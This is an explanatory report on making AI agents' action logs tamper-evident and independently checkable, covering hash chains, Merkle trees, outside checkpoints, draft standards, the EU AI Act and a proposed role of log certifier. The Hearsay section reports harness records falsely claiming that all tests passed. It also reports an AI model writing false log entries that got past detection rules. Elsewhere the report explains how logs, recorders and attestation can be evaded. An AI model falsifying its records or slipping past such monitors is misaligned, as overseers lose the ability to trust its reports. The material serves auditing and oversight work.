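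Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a valid signature in their format establishes who produced the record, but does not guarantee that the contents are true or reveal changes made before signing. The format allows the software to sign only when the conversation ends or at set points along the way. If an agent works all day and signs its log in the evening, the log could be edited for several hours without detection. The signer can also claim later that someone stole the key.

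Software produces these signatures, so a "signed log" may be one that no person has read, whereas a named person signs a court reporter's certificate. Signing takes very little computing, so most of the effort goes into guarding the key. Birkholz and colleagues describe protection that ranges from ordinary separation of programs on a computer to special hardware that resists physical tampering.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

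To check a hash chain, an investigator needs the log itself, which may contain the data of hundreds of customers who have nothing to do with the inquiry. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove that one entry belongs to the log without disclosing the others. For the shop's three entries, the software would build the tree like this:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives h1, h2 and h3.
2. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12. Since h3 has no partner, it hashes h3 with a copy of itself to get h33.
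3. It hashes h12 and h33 together. The result is called the root.

To prove that entry two was in the log, the shop gives the investigator that entry, h1 and h33. The investigator hashes the entry, combines the result with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h33. If the final hash matches a root that the investigator already trusts, the entry is genuine. The investigator never receives entries one or three.

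The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a recorder for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each) in a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof can show that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's, so the operator has only added to it. Zhang's recorder handled about 400 actions a second, with a typical delay of under 1.3 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a model may take to choose its next action.

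But a tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could alter the stored entries and build a new tree from them. The new root would differ from the old one, but only someone who had kept the old root could detect the change.

### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

A customer, an auditor or a regulator could keep checkpoints for an operator. A timestamping authority could too. This service receives a hash but never the log itself, adds the time and signs both. The operator could also publish the hashes in a public log that many people copy, or on a blockchain.

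Federal court reporters file their shorthand notes with the court clerk within 90 days. An agent's operator could similarly file a checkpoint of its log every few seconds, but the recipient would have only a short code, whereas the clerk has the notes themselves. If the operator deletes the log after 30 days, the checkpoint can prove that a log existed but cannot be used to recover any of it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder groups entries into batches of, for example, 100 and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then combines the tree's root, M, with the result from the previous batch:

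R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values before they are hashed. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte R on a blockchain. Because each R depends on the one before it, an operator cannot drop a whole batch without breaking the sequence.

The researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries, trying each kind of attack in ten places. The table shows how many attempts each set of tools detected.

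| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Write a second version of events | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. In the shop's log, that entry is the cancellation, which is probably the one an operator would most want to change. The tree caught these changes because it stored a hash of every entry in the batch. The last row is the most relevant to an operator who wants to mislead an investigator. The operator could write a false log with its own valid chain and tree, and only the outside checkpoint exposed this.

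Protection on this scale requires little time or storage. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per entry, compared with about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for the full system. The hash chain accounted for most of the typical delay. Roughly one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software had to finish a batch and sign the blockchain transaction.

The cost of the checkpoints depends on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that checkpointing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An agent logging one entry a second would produce that many in just over a day, and its operator would have up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before a checkpoint fixed it. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.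 These projections depend on network fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate.

Many operators would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare one with a timestamping authority or a public log, but they acknowledge that these may be cheaper if the parties agree on one in advance, as a shop and its regulator easily could. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies have to settle a dispute they never planned for. With any of these methods, someone outside the operator needs to notice if the checkpoints stop, because the operator could delay them to gain time to edit the log.

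### Logging standards in progress

Sharif's format and the one from Birkholz and colleagues are both Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Neither format is an adopted standard. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and the IETF says that people should cite it only as "work in progress".

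Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, posted the first version of the draft in March 2026. The IETF's status page listed it as an individual's draft with no working group backing it. Sharif labelled it "Standards Track", but that is an aim, not a status it has reached. The revised version of 19 August expires on 19 February 2027.

To protect privacy, Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their hashes instead. An investigator could see that the agent called `cancel_order` but would see only a hash of the order number. They would need to get the number from a separate system, and if the operator had already deleted it, the log alone would not show which order the agent cancelled. They could try hashing every order number until one matched, if they knew the exact format. Anyone else who obtained the log could do the same, so hashes protect short, predictable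 values poorly.

Operators may also have to erase personal data on request. Sharif's format replaces the erased entry with a marker that keeps the old hash, so the rest of the chain still passes verification. Readers can see that an entry is gone and what reason the operator gave. But an operator could remove an embarrassing entry and falsely cite privacy, and readers could not tell from the chain that the reason was false.

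Birkholz and colleagues' format records the messages, the tool inputs and results, and the model's written reasoning where it is available. These details make a log far more useful for explaining an incident, but also more sensitive, because tool calls can contain passwords and personal data. Some model providers encrypt the reasoning, so investigators would need the provider's help to read it. An optional field names the software that made the recording, which helps a reader judge whether the agent was recording itself.

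The first version of this draft expired on 29 August 2026, and Birkholz and colleagues dated the next one 31 August. Their slides for an IETF meeting, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, promise "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The first version of the draft, however, says that a signature does not guarantee truthful contents.

A related draft is further along, though it is not a finished standard either. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) and replaced it in September with a version under the group's own name. It mainly covers how agents prove their identity and permissions, but it also requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao points out that its minimum list of fields includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore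 meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to cancel an order, but not which order.

According to Zhao, two formal standards on AI logging were closer to completion in September 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Sharif claims that the draft supports both, but describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency. Operators should not rely on that part of the draft to show that they comply.

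### Article 12 of the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and trace how the system worked. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

Article 12 is most specific about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. According to Birkholz and colleagues, these systems must log when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The law does not specify who must write or certify the log itself. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent. A log that the operator's own harness writes and nobody else examines could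 meet the requirement.

These rules were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. On 8 July, the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), to postpone them. The EU cited late technical standards as one reason. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

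Under the amended Article 113, the part of the Act that contains Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of August 2026, although the revision came out more than three weeks after the change took effect.

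Many agents will not have to comply on either date, because Article 12 covers only high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it is part of, and one that handles lamp orders probably is not. The shop might still keep a log because its engineers need one.

The amending law also gives new powers to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some of these systems. These powers cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect a company's premises, seal its records and order it to keep data, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. Those experts could examine an agent's log to help the office monitor compliance, but their appointment does not make them certifiers on whom a court or an injured customer could rely.

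## Independent records of what an agent did

The shop's hash-chained log would pass every check even if the harness had failed to log a refund. To find out about the refund, an investigator needs an independent record, meaning one kept by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls. The payment company's account history is one example.

### Checking a claim about an agent

Companies make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and six co-authors set out how an auditor could check one. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor and the company agree on the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter, who writes those records, and how to decide. The auditor must also be able to get the records. There are three possible verdicts:

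- **Supported:** the records establish that the claim is true.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that it is false.
- **Undecidable:** the records fit both possibilities.

In an invented example, a company claims that its agent followed an email policy throughout March. The agent could send an attachment outside the company only if a user had given advance approval naming the recipient and the exact file. The agent's harness keeps a log, an authorization server stores the approvals, and a mail gateway records outgoing email.

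The agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain, but it shows three emails with attachments while the gateway's log shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness didn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same shared account. The server has no record of approval for the fourth email, but that breaks the policy only if the agent sent it. An auditor can't decide whether it did until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent the email.

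The example also covers other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings require approval, but there are no records of emails | Claim undecidable |
| All three logs agree on the recipient and file, and the server shows the user's approval | This email complied |
| The gateway shows a delivery, the agent's interface logged a confirmation, and the server's complete log has no approval | Claim contradicted |
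| The agent's log names no approval, and the company has lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable |
| The gateway shows a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log | This email undecidable |

A single unapproved email would contradict the claim that every email was approved. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's March log to an approval. Zhao and co-authors recommend that an auditor who returns "undecidable" also name the record that would have settled the question, so that the company can start keeping it.

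### Coverage, authorization and completeness

Zhao and co-authors argue that a claim about an agent's actions needs evidence that meets three conditions.

Coverage means that the evidence rules out any unrecorded action that broke the policy. A gateway's log can provide this if every relevant action has to pass through the gateway. The auditor then compares the gateway's log with the agent's. If the gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's log, that points to an omission, and an entry in the agent's log with no matching delivery may describe an email that never went out. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a company's customers and suppliers to confirm transactions and then look for them in the company's books.

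Authorization means that a person approved the action, including the details that determine its effect. Suppose a shop employee approves a refund of $20 and the agent sends $200. An entry that reads "refund approved" would fit either amount. A record written by the agent's own interface is also weak evidence of approval, which is why the logged confirmation in the email example did not count. Even a good approval record doesn't show what the employee understood, and people asked to approve every action separately may start approving without reading. Zhao and co-authors would accept approval of a defined batch, such as refunds of up to $20 for ten named customers.

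Completeness means no relevant entry is missing. The authors list it separately to warn that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot establish it.

### Why a log cannot prove itself complete

Zhao and co-authors prove this last point by comparing two histories. In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email C without approval, and the harness leaves C out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures.

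An auditor who reads only the log has to return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent had sent C, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it hadn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The same is true of any spotless log, however long or strongly signed, because the agent could always have done one more thing that the harness didn't log.

A gateway's log would list C in only one of the two histories. If it listed C and a complete approval log had no entry for C, the auditor could return "contradicted".

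The proof depends on these assumptions: the team that runs the agent may leave actions out of its records but never invents any; independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems; the team can't alter those records; and any approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

Real harnesses can log actions that never happened, as the next experiment shows. That possibility makes the operator's log even weaker support for a claim. It also weakens a "contradicted" verdict that relies on the agent's own entry to show that an action took place. The assumption about accounts is optimistic too, because people share and steal passwords.

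Zhao and co-authors also use "independent" more loosely than people reviewing an incident should. In their model, a mail gateway counts as independent if another team in the same company runs it. That may be good enough for an internal audit, but not if customers are suing the company, because both teams work for the defendant.

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the method has not yet been tested on real records. The paper suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the evidence and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

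### An experiment with 28 false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside log could expose a harness that kept a false record. They named the paper after the legal rule that generally stops a party from using its own out-of-court statement to prove that what it said is true.

Their outside log copies everything that passes between the harness and the model, and records every program that starts and every file that changes on the agent's computer. The harness can't easily avoid either kind of logging, because it has to call the model to get its next step and then carry that step out. Software compares this log with the harness's own record, as an auditor would compare a gateway's log with an agent's, and reports anything that appears in only one of them.

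The researchers ran a coding agent 28 times on 14 programming tasks. In 14 runs, the harness's record left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, the record included a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. A hash chain over the harness's record flagged none of the 28 runs, while comparing the record with the outside log flagged all of them and raised no false alarms on 28 accurate records from the same harness.

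The hash chain worked as intended, since nobody had changed these records afterwards. They were false from the start.

Careful reading did not help much either. Dai and colleagues gave the 14 records with the invented statement to an AI model acting as an investigator. The model quoted the statement in all 14 answers, but labeled the words as the agent's own. In a separate test, the researchers altered copies of 115 records. The AI investigator with the fewest false alarms detected about half of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unaltered copies. Another detected 85 percent of the alterations but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered copies.

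The 28 runs were the easiest test for the outside log, since the researchers knew in advance what was false. They went on to harder ones:

| Test | False records caught | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records false from the start | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered records from agents using a second model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered records from agents using a third model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

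The single false alarm in the middle row makes the software look better than it is. A harness sometimes has a legitimate reason to write text that never reaches the model, so the software needs a list of exceptions. The researchers added to that list after reading the records, and without those additions the software would have flagged 37 honest records. The last row is stronger evidence because the researchers committed to the rules and exceptions before the first run.

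Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would get past them. In the first round, it found one weakness and got 35 entries through. After the researchers changed one line of code, the model failed in all 50 attempts of the second round. But the stricter rule wrongly flagged two of 21 honest records from one harness.

### Omissions that nobody planted

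The outside log also showed gaps that the researchers had not created. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, had left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9 percent) out of its saved records. In most of these cases, the model had requested several tools at once, which SWE-agent doesn't allow. SWE-agent rejected the calls and notified the model, but saved neither the calls nor the rejection. The omissions weren't meant to deceive anyone, but an investigator who relied on the saved records would not know that the model had attempted these calls.

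Such gaps are hard to find because operators rarely have anything to compare their logs with. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against a source the framework hadn't written. Three met part of this standard. An AI model scored the frameworks, and another company's model checked the scores. The sample included only software with public code, so some commercial products may do better.

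### When the outside log is wrong too

A harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in its record, and the log of the model's traffic would then contain it too. Dai and colleagues tested this with runs in which the harness reported a failed software test as a pass. The traffic log repeated the false result and misled an AI investigator. The log of programs on the computer also recorded the code that the test program returned when it finished, which exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An outside log is therefore more useful if it records what the computer did as well as what the model read.

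The operator ran the outside log in these experiments, so a dishonest operator could have rewritten it. The company that supplies the model may hold another copy, since it receives every request. The researchers retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 model calls within a day, and all matched the outside log exactly.

A model supplier's records can help show that a shop has edited its own. They are less trustworthy when the model itself may be to blame, because the supplier then has a stake in the outcome. The supplier may also have deleted its copy by the time anyone asks, or decline to share it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that investigators outside the supplier often depend on its voluntary cooperation to get lasting evidence.

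The experiment covered five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that works for days across many companies' systems would be much harder to watch. In the shop example, a log on the shop's computer could show that the model sent a refund request and received the reply "refund sent", but only the payment company would know whether the customer got the money.

### Receipts signed by the services that agents use

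The payment company could provide evidence by signing a receipt for every request from an agent. Court reporting follows the same principle, because neither side writes the official record of what it said.

Suppose the shop owner authorises an agent to issue refunds. One way to handle the receipts works like this:

1. The owner's software gives the agent a digital token that proves its authority. The token also contains a public key with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the owner can read.
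2. The agent presents the token to the payment company and asks for a refund.
3. The payment company checks the token and makes the refund.
4. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, and hashes of the request and the result.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs it with its own private key and sends it to a public log.
6. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

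Neither the agent nor the software that runs it has the payment company's private key, so neither can forge a receipt. The public log is a Merkle tree, and outside witnesses also sign its root, which makes it hard for anyone to remove a receipt unnoticed. Other people can see that the payment company issued a receipt, but they can't read it.

This takes very little computing time. On a laptop, creating a receipt typically takes about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one takes about 0.28, so the owner could check a day's worth of 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. These times don't include sending the receipt to the public log, but the payment company can do that after it has replied to the agent. Each receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte.

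The biggest gap is actions that involve no outside service. If the agent deletes customer files from the shop's own computer, nobody issues a receipt, and the owner sees the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing.

The owner may also not receive every receipt. A log's operator could return ten receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten returned would still pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services send their receipts to several logs.

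A service might also lie. If the payment company colluded with whoever ran the agent, it could sign a receipt for a refund it never made. If several services took part in the transaction, a missing receipt from one of them might reveal the lie. Even without collusion, the payment company has its own interests. If it paid a refund twice by mistake, it is a party to the dispute, whereas a court reporter has no part in the events witnesses describe.

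Encryption protects customers' privacy but also gives the agent's owner control over the evidence. If the shop both owns and runs the agent, an injured customer would need the shop's help to read the receipts. Services could encrypt a second copy for a regulator, though current versions of the scheme don't do this.

No service had adopted these receipts by June 2026. Services would bear the cost, and the benefit would go mostly to agents' owners. Services could start adopting them if a law required receipts or if payment systems settled only transactions that had one.

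Companies could instead sign their own logs and agree to share them after an incident. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends this for agents that work across company boundaries. A signature makes it hard for a company to change its account later, though, as the report points out, it does not prove that the action happened. If the shop's log and the payment company's log disagree, an investigator at least knows where to start. The companies also need a shared way of identifying agents, because otherwise nobody can match the entries in one log to those in the other.

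### What hardware attestation proves

A different way to make the operator's log more trustworthy is to prove which software wrote it, through hardware attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to show that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter. It works as follows:

1. A protected area of the computer, which even the operating system can't look into, loads the program. The hardware calculates a hash of the program's code, called the measurement.
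2. The program runs the agent and the filter, produces a reply and hashes the user's message together with the reply.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and this second hash. The operator does not have the signing key.
4. The user calculates the expected measurement from the program's published code and compares it with the one in the statement. The user also checks the signature and the hash of the message and reply.

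If everything matches, the user knows that this program, including the filter, produced this reply to this message. The operator can keep the agent's instructions secret, because the program loads them after the hardware has measured it.

Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to change the filter's code, the signed statement or the reply, and the checks caught all of them. Running inside the protected area made the filter and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower, and signing each statement took another tenth of a second. The computer was inexpensive at 19 cents an hour, but that was about 18 times the price of a typical unprotected one that could run the agent.

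A valid attestation doesn't show that the filter works well. One filter in the study caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and its attestation would still be valid when it missed one. A malicious operator could also study the published code for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn companies not to advertise the technique as proof of safety.

The measurement may also cover less than people expect. In this study, the agent used a model that ran on another company's computers, so the hardware measured the program that called the model but not the model itself. An investigator would need other evidence to find out which version of the model had cancelled an order.

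The study used Amazon's cloud, so users had to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the key. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check shows that a genuine protected area started with the approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the protection and whether the list of approved software is up to date. A user should also send a new random number for the hardware to include in its statement. Otherwise, the operator could reuse a statement made before it changed the software.

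Attestation could still stop the shop from editing a log entry and signing it again. The signing key would exist only inside the protected area, where the approved program would sign each entry as it arrived. But the shop could keep an event from reaching the program.

### How far an agent log resembles a flight recorder

Engineers often compare a sealed log of this kind to an aircraft's flight recorders, or black boxes. These store instrument readings and cockpit sound in crash-resistant cases, and official investigators read them after an accident. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) borrows the term for a tamper-evident record of selected critical steps, kept outside the environment the agents can influence.

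Bindschaedler and colleagues also called their recorder a flight recorder. Each entry has fixed fields for the action the model proposed, the rules the harness checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. It also records which documents the agent had used, which software versions were running and whether another agent had delegated the task. This structure makes investigations much quicker. In a search for decisions by safety filters, every result from the structured entries was relevant, compared with about one in 77 from an ordinary text search.

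The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the form of this reasoning varies between models, that recording it raises privacy concerns, and that suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it. An aircraft investigator can listen to the pilots discussing a problem, but an investigator using this recorder would have only the agent's actions.

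Agent recorders are less like aircraft recorders in how they receive information. An aircraft's sensors and microphones connect to its recorders through wiring that regulators have approved and mechanics test. An agent's recorder usually depends on the harness to send it events. Hardware attestation can show that the approved recorder is in place, but not that every source of events is connected to it. If an attacker takes over the computer, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder can protect the earlier entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

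An operator could also run the agent without the recorder. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) discusses the same problem in research, where a scientist might run an experiment many times and publish only the best result. It proposes that an independent service with no stake in publication hold the signing key and register every run it observes, including the failures. A scientist could still do extra runs on a computer the service does not monitor. An airline would find it harder to hide an unrecorded flight, because aircraft are large and air traffic controllers keep their own records of where they went.

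Even a complete recording needs interpretation. An altitude reading means the same thing on every flight, so investigators can compare it with the height of the ground. But the entry `cancel_order A-119` in the shop's log would look the same whether the cancellation was excellent service or an expensive mistake.

Software can make some of these judgements. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer stayed within limits based on the job it had permission to do, rather than attesting only which software was running. A similar system could check that the shop's agent cancelled orders only for the customer it was talking to. It could not easily check that the customer no longer wanted those orders, because the customer may have ordered two lamps on purpose.

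## What a certifier of agent logs would check and sign

Unlike a court reporter, who certifies words they heard, a log certifier would rarely have watched the agent work, so they would have to base their certificate mainly on comparing the operator's log with records that other people kept. No regulator or professional body appears to have defined this job, so any description of it has to draw on court reporting, auditing and computer forensics.

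### The role beside a court reporter's

| Feature | Court reporter | Log certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Passes dictation tests and written papers | Finds planted omissions and edits in test logs, and passes papers on agents and evidence |
| Disinterest | Has no family, work or financial tie to the parties in a deposition | Has no such tie to the operator, the model's supplier, the harness's maker or anyone claiming for harm |
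| Method | Hears the words and takes them down | Compares the log with independent records |
| Certificate | States that the transcript is true and correct | States which checks they made, the results and the gaps |
| Retention | Files or keeps the original notes, often for years | Keeps copies of the log, the independent records and their own working notes |
| Discipline | Can lose their licence | Could lose their licence if a licensing board existed |
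| Legal effect | Federal courts presume that the transcript is correct | Courts presume nothing |

An exam should set separate limits for misses and false alarms on its test logs, because a candidate who declared every log incomplete would never miss an omission. Zhao and co-authors tested a similar strategy in a benchmark of whether software can spot agents with more permissions than their tasks need. Across 1,187 agent configurations, a rule that flagged every one scored 0.601 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. That was barely below the 0.654 scored by a combination of five rules based on security guidance.

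The requirement that a certifier be disinterested would also have to cover earlier work for the operator. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that assesses technology companies, argues in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. A certifier who had advised the online shop on which events to log would have a reason to overlook that refunds were missing from the list.

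The presumption that a transcript is correct comes from a statute about court reporters, and no similar statute covers agent logs. A log certifier could still testify as an expert witness, and a judge or jury would decide how much to believe. A legislature could create a presumption for certified logs, but the presumption would be fair only if the other side could inspect the records behind the certificate, as anyone can inspect a federal reporter's shorthand notes. The certifier would need to keep copies of those records, because the operator might delete the originals after 30 days. The copies would contain customers' data, so the certifier should keep no more than the checks require.

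### Controlling capture or examining the log afterwards

In one version of the role, the certifier starts work before the agent does. They list every route by which the agent can affect the outside world, such as email, payments and the order database. They put a gateway they control on each route and block any others. They record which model and harness are running and receive checkpoints of the operator's log throughout the day.

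An agent can act faster than anyone can read, so software would do most of the monitoring. The certifier would be responsible for making sure the software worked. They could test it by sending a one-cent refund each morning and checking that it appeared in every record, as the operator of courtroom recording equipment speaks into each microphone before a hearing. If the gateway stopped recording, the certifier could pause the agent, as a court reporter can interrupt a witness.

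This version gives the best evidence, but it is expensive and intrusive. The certifier would see customers' data all the time, and a fault in its gateway could stop the shop from trading. The certifier would also become part of the system, so if its gateway dropped a refund, it would have a stake in the incident review.

In the other version, the certifier starts work after an incident and uses the records that still exist, like a typist transcribing a recording of a hearing they did not attend. This costs nothing until something goes wrong, and it does not interfere with the agent. But the certifier cannot recover an event that nobody recorded, and the payment company or the mail gateway may already have deleted its copy.

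A compromise would suit many operators better. The operator could file checkpoints with the certifier from the first day and arrange for outside services to keep their records for a fixed period. The certifier would examine the log only if someone asked. The checkpoints would expose any attempt to rewrite the log after an incident.

### The checks, in order

Suppose the shop claims that its log contains every refund its agent made in March. The shop and the certifier first agree on what counts as a refund, which records they will use to decide whether the claim is true, and how they will decide. The certifier then makes four checks.

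To identify the system, the certifier compares the model and harness versions, tool descriptions and controls such as spending limits in the log with those the shop had approved. An update can change what an entry means. For example, if `issue_refund` began to include postage on 10 March, the same call would pay out more on the 11th than on the 9th.

Hardware attestation can help identify the harness, but not always the model. There is also no standard list of what to compare. Zhao and co-authors point out that draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work. The templates therefore don't specify where to record a spending limit.

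The certifier recalculates every hash in the chain, checks the signatures with a public key obtained from someone other than the shop, and compares the result with checkpoints held by an outside party. If a timestamping authority received a checkpoint every midnight, a match rules out changes made after a day's checkpoint but not edits made earlier that day. Without an outside checkpoint, the certifier can report only that the log is internally consistent.

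A certifier would reconcile the log with independent records in both directions. For example, the certifier would look for each logged refund in the payment company's history, which tests what international auditing standards call occurrence. The certifier would also check that every refund in that history appears in the log, which tests completeness.

Suppose the log lists 1,238 refunds and the payment company lists 1,240 from the agent's account. The totals differ by only two, but matching the refunds one by one gives a worse result:

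| Where the refund appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both records | 1,236 |
| Only the agent's log | 2 |
| Only the payment company's history | 4 |

The two that appear only in the log may be requests that failed. The four that appear only in the payment company's history are more serious because money left the shop without a log entry. They do not prove that the harness omitted anything, because an employee may have used the agent's account.

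The certifier should match each refund's customer and amount as well as its reference number. Otherwise, a $200 refund could pass as the $20 one that the agent logged. If the log has no reference numbers, the certifier may be unable to distinguish between two $20 refunds made to the same customer a minute apart.

The certifier would **list the gaps**, including the six unmatched refunds, any hour for which a record is missing, and any kind of action that only the harness recorded, such as deleting files on the shop's own computer. Zhao and co-authors recommend reporting a lost record as a failure, separately from the verdict on the claim. Otherwise, an operator that loses an inconvenient record could get a cleaner report than one that keeps it.

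### How many actions to sample

Software can match all 1,240 refunds almost instantly if both records use the same reference numbers. Sampling makes sense when each match takes human effort, such as asking a delivery company to look up a parcel.

If a share p of the actions is missing from the log, and the certifier picks n actions at random from the independent record, the chance of finding at least one omission is:

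P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one action in 1,000 is missing, each action picked has a 0.999 chance of being in the log. For a 95 percent chance of finding an omission, the chance that all n are in the log has to fall to 5 percent:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The certifier therefore needs about 3,000 actions. The number grows quickly as omissions become rarer:

| Share of actions missing from the log | Sample for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
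|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The sample has to come from the independent record, because an auditor who checked all 1,238 log entries would still miss the four unlogged refunds. The certifier also has to choose the sample, because an operator who knew that a refund was unlogged could leave it out of the sample.

The formula assumes that the certifier recognises every omission in the sample. A certifier who overlooked half of them would need to check about 6,000 actions instead of 3,000.

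A clean sample supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose the certifier picks 3,000 of a year's 100,000 refunds and finds them all in the log. If 100 or more had been missing, the sample would probably have included at least one of them, but 20 could easily be missing. The result also doesn't cover emails or cancelled orders.

Sampling is a poor way to catch someone hiding one particular action. If a single refund out of 100,000 is missing, a sample of 3,000 has a 3 percent chance of including it. After an incident, the certifier should therefore match every action from the period in question and use sampling only to estimate the log's overall reliability.

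### A draft certificate

Here is an invented certificate for the shop's March log, from a certifier who examined it afterwards:

> I examined the log of the shop's order agent for 1–31 March 2026. I have no family, work or financial tie to the shop, its suppliers or anyone claiming against it, apart from my fee for this examination. The shop paid the fee, which did not depend on my findings.
>
> 1. **System.** Every entry names the model and harness versions that the shop had approved for that date. I did not independently verify which model ran.
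> 2. **Integrity.** All 48,210 entries passed the hash-chain check and agreed with 31 daily checkpoints held by a timestamping authority. This check would not reveal a change made before that day's checkpoint.
> 3. **Reconciliation.** I compared every refund in the log with the payment company's history for the agent's account. Of these, 1,236 matched by reference number, customer and amount. Two appear only in the log and four only in the payment company's history. The annex lists all six.
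> 4. **Limits.** I found no independent record of files deleted on the shop's own computers. I did not examine why the agent made any refund or whether it should have.
>
> I will keep copies of the log, the payment history and my working notes until 31 March 2033.
>
> *Signature, name, licence number and date*

The certificate leaves out the words "true and complete", which some court reporters use, because no check of the log alone can support them. It also attributes the four unlogged refunds to the agent's account rather than to the agent, because the certifier could not tell who had used the account.

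The seven-year retention period is arbitrary. A real one should last at least as long as people have to sue.

A certifier who had controlled capture could also state which routes their gateway covered, when it was running and whether their test refunds had appeared. They still could not rule out a route they had missed.

### Certifying electronic records for a federal court

US federal courts already accept a signed certificate in place of live testimony that an electronic record is genuine. Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under both rules, a "qualified person" signs the certificate, and the other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record.

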